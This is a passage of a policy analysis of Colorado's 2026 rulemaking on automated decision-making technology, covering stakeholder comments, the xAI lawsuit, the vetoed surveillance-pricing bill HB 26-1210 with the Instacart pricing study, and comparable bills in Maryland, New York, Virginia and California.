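The August draft offered the rental applicant a protection more useful than a later penalty. According to SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), companies would have to put an adverse decision on hold, where possible, while they handled a correction or a human review. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and banks, objected that the statute creates no such duty. The attorney general could reply that a right to reconsideration does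 little for an applicant once someone else has rented the apartment. Even so, the requirement is one of the riskier parts of the draft because it would impose a substantial new burden that legislators never mentioned.

### Business objections and the October draft

Business groups agreed that the rules went beyond the statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warned that the August draft could cover ordinary business activity. AFSA (2026), which represents financial services providers, thought several provisions exceeded the attorney general's authority. SIFMA's list of such provisions included the disclosure of scores, inferences and automatic-denial factors, but not the requirement to give principal reasons.

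One of SIFMA's weaker points is its objection that the draft borrowed an appeals process from the Privacy Act. The attorney general has a good answer for corrections, because the 2026 Act itself says that people may correct data "consistent with" the section of the Privacy Act that contains that process. The Act gives him less support for appeals over human review.

The attorney general issued a revised draft on 6 October, about two weeks after the deadline listed on the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The draft moved toward business's position on which outputs are too minor to count. The August notice had offered two standards, one of which depended only on whether the output's own effect was trivial. The revised draft uses the standard SIFMA preferred, which depends on the output's weight relative to the other evidence and on whether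 a qualified person reached an independent judgment.

The draft rules also presumed that an output had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the result agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said this confuses correlation with causation. A careful manager who independently agrees with an accurate tool would indeed trigger the presumption, but the company can rebut it by showing what the manager reviewed. The company has that evidence and the applicant doesn't, so it makes sense to ask the company for it. The statute also expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions on this point.

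The revised draft still required companies to name their data sources. Crenshaw argued that the statute's reference to "categories" would be pointless if companies had to name every source. But the statute lists "types, categories, and sources of personal data", so the categories describe the data and the sources are a separate item. His argument against presuming that a landlord knows where its vendor's data originally came from was stronger, because the statute limits this disclosure to what the deployer receives from the developer.

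On human review, Crenshaw wrote that the law requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. He left out the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software's output. SIFMA said that a reviewer's competence and authority should matter more than whether they work in a separate department, which seems reasonable. But it also asked that companies be allowed to refuse reviews of high-volume decisions, such as rejected job applications, if they disclosed the criteria. Companies are most likely to automate those decisions, so the exception would remove much of the right to review. SIFMA's position is more helpful to our applicant, because the August draft presumed that review is reasonable when someone irreversibly loses a "basic human need", and SIFMA's proposed definition of that phrase includes shelter.

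Nearly all the business groups wanted more time. At the hearing on 26 October, technology and banking groups complained about the schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. SIFMA accepted that the attorney general cannot change the start date in the statute, but asked him not to enforce the rules until January 2028. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after the final rules and for a published estimate of the costs. The attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw was right that this promise is not binding. The complaint about the schedule was fair, since companies would have only weeks to build systems around the final text, but it justifies a short grace period, not weaker rules.

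EPIC and its partners filed new comments on the day of the hearing. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but said deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Kara Williams testified at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to do so. Her concern is plausible because, according to Crenshaw, the October draft now lets a company rebut the presumption of influence by showing that it applied a hard cut-off consistently. If that includes a cut-off on a score the software produced, a landlord who automatically rejected everyone scoring below 600 could escape the disclosure duty, even though the software had in effect made the decision.

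### The xAI lawsuit and federal pressure

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 Act, arguing that it violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause. The US Justice Department then moved to intervene. EPIC noted that xAI mainly challenged the algorithmic discrimination provisions and that their repeal might make some or all of the suit moot. Disclosure duties remain, however, so a company could still challenge them on free speech grounds.

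In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the suit could also delay the new law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended, although the 2026 Act had not yet taken effect. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the compliance date. In early December, it was unclear whether the court had ruled or the attorney general had adopted final rules.

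The federal campaign against Colorado's law continued after its repeal. In July, Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that a new federal proposal singled out the state's algorithmic discrimination provisions, which legislators had already repealed. The Federal Trade Commission did not think Colorado had narrowed its law enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Polis had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Attorney General Weiser and 39 colleagues opposed.

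EPIC replied to the commission on 31 July, arguing that regulation can reduce the risks of AI while giving small firms and large technology companies the same clear rules (EPIC, 2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal move to override state AI laws since December 2025 and maintains that no president or agency can erase them. EPIC is right about the president, who cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. Its claim about agencies is harder to defend, because a federal rule can override state law if Congress has given the agency that power.

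## Surveillance pricing and AI decision bills in Colorado and other states

Colorado legislators passed House Bill 26-1210 in the same session in which they replaced the 2024 Act. The bill was against surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set an individual price for each customer, and also covered surveillance wage-setting, which applies the same method to pay. Schroeder testified for it before the House Business Affairs and Labor Committee on 12 March 2026. In the one sentence of her testimony that EPIC (2026) published, she said Coloradans reasonably expect to receive fair pay and the same prices as their neighbors, "not have their personal data exploited to more efficiently empty their wallets".

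Tom McBrien, an EPIC lawyer, spoke for the bill in a Senate committee on 21 April. He described algorithms that infer the most a customer will pay or the least a worker will accept, and called this "a frightening trend in the midst of an ongoing cost of living crisis", according to EPIC (2026). McBrien, Schroeder, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji also signed a longer letter to the committee, so its arguments are Schroeder's as well as EPIC's.

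### How personal data becomes a price or a wage

In the letter, EPIC (2026) explains how retailers use personal data to set prices. A retailer collects data on its customers and can buy more from data brokers, companies that compile and sell profiles of people. The brokers sort people into categories such as expectant mothers, people with symptoms of depression, and older people in financial trouble. Software then uses the profile to estimate how much a customer is willing to pay, and the retailer adjusts the price to match.

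Coupons can have the same effect as charging customers different prices. EPIC gives the example of a store that charges some customers $5.99 for a six-pack and others $7.99, which many people would consider unfair. The store could instead raise the price to $7.99 for everyone and send a $2 coupon only to customers whom software rates as sensitive to price. Eagle Eye, a company that sells such technology, claims to send more than a billion individualized discounts a week. It tells retailers they can avoid "over-discounting customers who would have purchased anyway".

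The letter also claims that surveillance pricing often targets the people who can least afford it. But in the six-pack example, the coupon goes to the customers most sensitive to price, many of whom are probably short of money. The claim is more plausible for purchases people can't delay or make elsewhere, such as medicine, because a poor customer may have to pay whatever the seller asks.

When used to set wages, the software estimates how little a worker will accept. If a driver takes almost every job near the end of the month, a delivery app might offer that driver less. EPIC says that millions of gig workers already have their pay set this way and that the practice is spreading to nursing. It cites a 2022 survey of hundreds of gig workers in the Denver area, in which drivers took home an average of $5.49 an hour after expenses. The survey is evidence of very low pay, but it doesn't show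 that the use of personal data caused it.

### What the bill banned and allowed

The final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* banned using software that analyzes "surveillance data" to set an individual's price or wage. The term covered data about a person's traits or online behavior that a company got by observation or inference, including data it bought. The ban also covered prices and wages set for groups of people with similar characteristics, so a store could not avoid it by sorting customers into tiers. The ban applied only if the software was a "substantial factor" in the price or wage, meaning more than a minor or incidental one.

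A company could still charge different prices if it could show that the difference came from its costs or supply and demand. It could offer public discounts to groups such as students, teachers and seniors, and equal discounts to all members of a loyalty program. It could also offer a lower price to a customer who complained or asked to cancel. Credit decisions by licensed lenders were exempt. Insurers already subject to Colorado's law on insurance algorithms were also exempt.

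Employers that used such software could base individual pay only on seniority or on data directly related to the job, such as performance. They had to tell workers which data they used and how, and let workers challenge mistakes. The bill did not cover government employees or decisions not to hire someone new.

A violation of HB 26-1210 would have been a deceptive trade practice. The attorney general, a district attorney or a harmed individual could therefore have sued under existing consumer law, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1210 Fiscal Note* (2026). Both of Colorado's AI Acts denied individuals this right to sue.

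### The Instacart experiment

EPIC's main evidence on prices came from a study of the grocery delivery platform Instacart, reported in Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025). Groundwork, a think tank, ran five tests with Consumer Reports and the media nonprofit More Perfect Union in September 2025, at two Target and three Safeway stores. In each test, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items to their online carts at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices without buying anything. Most took part by video call. The researchers collected data from 437 people and analyzed 193 submissions after removing incomplete or incorrect ones.

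About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13% and reached 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7% on average. Instacart estimates that a household of four spends $17,424 a year on groceries, and 7% of that is about $1,200.

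EPIC's letter describes the $1,200 as a potential yearly increase for "the average customer", but the study's figure is for a household of four that faces the average price gap all year. If Instacart assigned prices at random, as it says it did, most households would sometimes get the lower price, and their yearly increase would be smaller.

A bigger problem for EPIC is that the study did not find surveillance pricing. The researchers found no statistically meaningful effect of age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart on the price differences, although with so few participants they could have missed a small one. Instacart told them that the price tests used no personal data, though brands advertising on the platform may use behavioral data to decide on discounts. The company ended the tests on 22 December 2025, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much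 shoppers would pay* (2025). HB26-1210 would probably have allowed the tests, because it applied only to software that analyzes data about people.

The study shows how easily a platform can charge different prices without customers noticing. That makes it harder to know how common surveillance pricing is, and supports at least a disclosure rule. New York already requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Groundwork Collaborative points out that the notice doesn't have to reveal which data the company used or whether the price went up or down.

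### Lawsuits, lost discounts and the veto

Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, testified against the bill at the same House hearing as Schroeder. In her written testimony, she agreed that charging a diabetic customer more for medical supplies would be a serious harm (NetChoice, 2026). But she thought the bill's definitions were broad enough to cover inventory tools and ordinary pricing software. She also warned of penalties of up to $10,000 per transaction and costly class actions.

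She was objecting to the bill as introduced, which covered systems that "assist, inform, or replace" human decisions, according to the summary printed with the committee version of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1210* (2026) shows that after the witnesses spoke, the committee replaced the entire text and approved the new version 7 to 6. The new text added the "substantial factor" test, which addressed much of the objection about ordinary software. It dropped the bill's own provisions on penalties and class actions, but existing consumer law still let individuals sue and allowed higher penalties than the bill had, so NetChoice's concern about lawsuits remained reasonable.

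Business groups disagreed about how the bill would affect small firms. In *Statement for the Record*, Sarkash (2026) told senators on behalf of Small Business Majority that small firms can't afford these pricing systems and need protection from companies that can. Kouri Marshall of Chamber of Progress replied in the same collection of Senate testimony that targeted coupons help small firms win customers from national chains. He also said there was no conclusive evidence that companies use personal data to charge individuals more, a claim the Instacart study doesn't refute.

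Marshall was right that the exceptions left out some popular discounts. The bill would not have let a store use its app to send a family a $2 coupon for the cereal they buy every week, because loyalty discounts had to be available to all members on equal terms. It would also have banned automatic offers to customers who left items in an online cart, since they had not complained or asked for anything.

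His polling evidence was weaker. Chamber of Progress commissioned a survey in which 70% of Colorado adults opposed a ban on personalized discounts. The survey's examples included student and senior pricing, which the bill expressly allowed, so it measured opposition to a much broader ban.

The Senate passed an amended version 19 to 15 on 6 May, and the House approved it 41 to 23 the next day, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). Polis vetoed the bill on 2 June. In his veto letter, quoted in KUNC's *Polis vetoes “surveillance pricing,” arbitration and plastic waste reduction bills* (2026), he objected that the bill covered "any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount". That was incorrect, because the bill's definition of a substantial factor excluded incidental factors. He also said the 2026 Act made the bill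 redundant, but the Act does not cover groceries or ban individual prices for anything.

Polis's best argument was that the bill would punish lower prices as well as higher ones. EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) replied that this "just isn't true" and pointed to the bill's long list of exemptions. Even with those exemptions, the bill would have banned the cereal coupon, and EPIC's Senate letter had praised the bill for disallowing secret individual discounts. EPIC would have done better to defend that ban openly because, as in the six-pack example, a coupon can hide a price increase.

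Maryland's 2026 law bans surveillance pricing in grocery stores when it leads to higher prices for shoppers, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). A similar limit in Colorado would have answered Polis's objection, but a store might get around it by raising the regular price for everyone and sending coupons to selected customers. To prevent that, a law would need a way to establish the regular price.

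EPIC asked legislators to pass the Colorado bill again in the next session. The sponsors had already tried once before, in 2025, when Representative Javier Mabrey introduced a similar bill. He and his co-sponsor asked a committee not to advance it after heavy opposition from industry. Polis is in his final year as governor, so a bill passed next session would go to his successor.

### Maryland, New York and Virginia

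EPIC also took positions on AI decision bills outside Colorado, usually through Kara Williams. The table includes California's rules, which a state agency wrote under an existing privacy law.

| Measure | EPIC's position | Assessments and testing | Lawsuits by individuals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland SB 936 (2025) | Supported with the sponsor's amendments; Williams testified | Testing for bias and inaccuracy | Limited right | Not enacted |
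| Maryland HB 1331 (2025) | Supported, with changes; Williams testified | Testing and documentation | None | Not enacted |
| New York AI Act | Supported; Williams testified | Regular independent audits, with reports to regulators | Yes | Pending in January 2026 |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Opposed in testimony and a letter | Impact assessments | None | Vetoed in March 2025 |
| California rules | Praised the first draft, criticized later ones; Williams and John Davisson spoke | Risk assessments | None under these rules | Adopted in July 2025 |

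The New York bill came closest to what EPIC wanted. EPIC (2026) reports that the bill would ban algorithmic discrimination and let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it. The bill's provisions for independent audits and a right to sue are both on EPIC's Scorecard.

According to EPIC (2025), the introduced version of Maryland's SB 936 was based on a Virginia bill that EPIC disliked, and it let companies decide for themselves that the law did not apply to them. Senator Katie Fry Hester, the sponsor, presented amendments at the hearing, and Williams supported the bill with those changes.

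EPIC supported HB 1331 even though it needed more work. In testimony signed by Fitzgerald and Williams, EPIC (2025) objected that a company could refuse an appeal if it thought the appeal was not in the consumer's "best interest". The bill also did not clearly entitle people to an explanation, contained a rebuttable presumption like Colorado's, and barred individuals from suing. EPIC argued that the presumption would make enforcement more expensive because the attorney general would have to overcome it as well as prove a violation.

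Virginia's HB 2094 also left enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). EPIC (2025) opposed the bill in a letter to Virginia lawmakers, criticizing its narrow scope, broad exemptions, liability shields and enforcement. IAPP's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* reports EPIC's complaint that the bill exempted health care and insurance and covered only systems intended to make automated decisions. EPIC supported HB 1331 even though it had no right to sue, so the lack of one can't by itself explain EPIC's opposition in Virginia. How easily companies could avoid the law altogether seems to have mattered more.

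IAPP reports that Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the amended Virginia bill, though this does not show that either of them wrote it. According to EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), other industry groups asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto the bill because they thought it would stifle innovation. Youngkin agreed and vetoed it, calling it a "burdensome" framework in *Governor's Veto*, while EPIC had thought it would be almost meaningless in practice.

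### How California narrowed its definition

Much depends on how California's rules define an automated decision. For example, a landlord's software might score every applicant, and a manager might look at the score along with pay slips and references before deciding.

In Maryland, EPIC proposed covering any output that a company uses as "a basis or partial basis" for a decision. The law would then apply to a landlord whose manager used a score to help choose a tenant. California's early draft covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning its output was a "key factor" in that decision. Under that draft, the landlord could argue that the applicant's references had mattered more than the score.

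In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules from software that "facilitates" human decision-making to software that replaces or "substantially replaces" it. The new wording doesn't cover a software-generated score if the manager using it understands it, considers other information, and has the power to decide differently. The change therefore excluded many systems that advise a person, even when that person usually follows the advice.

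One argument for the narrower wording is that the new test gives companies a reason to have a trained person review each decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* also asked for a clearer standard focused on the riskiest uses. But an applicant can't see whether the manager weighed the evidence or just approved the score. Consumer Reports had already warned that companies would interpret "key factor" as narrowly as possible, and said the May draft narrowed the scope much further.

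EPIC had welcomed the first draft. In February 2025, it and the Consumer Federation of America commended the agency and suggested six improvements (EPIC, 2025). By May, Williams (2025) told the agency that EPIC was "very disappointed" and that the drafts had weakened as technology industry pressure grew. A letter on EPIC's website, *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2025), called the May changes "significant concessions" to that pressure.

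At least one group, the think tank TechFreedom (2025), wrote that it had "implored" the agency to narrow the definition, and it praised the change. Its letter does not show that a technology company supplied the new wording.

John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, addressed the agency's board on 24 July 2025. The board adopted the rules that day with the narrower test. California's privacy law lets individuals sue only over data breaches, so the agency and the state attorney general enforce the rules. Companies that already use covered systems must comply by 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's 2026 Act begins to apply.
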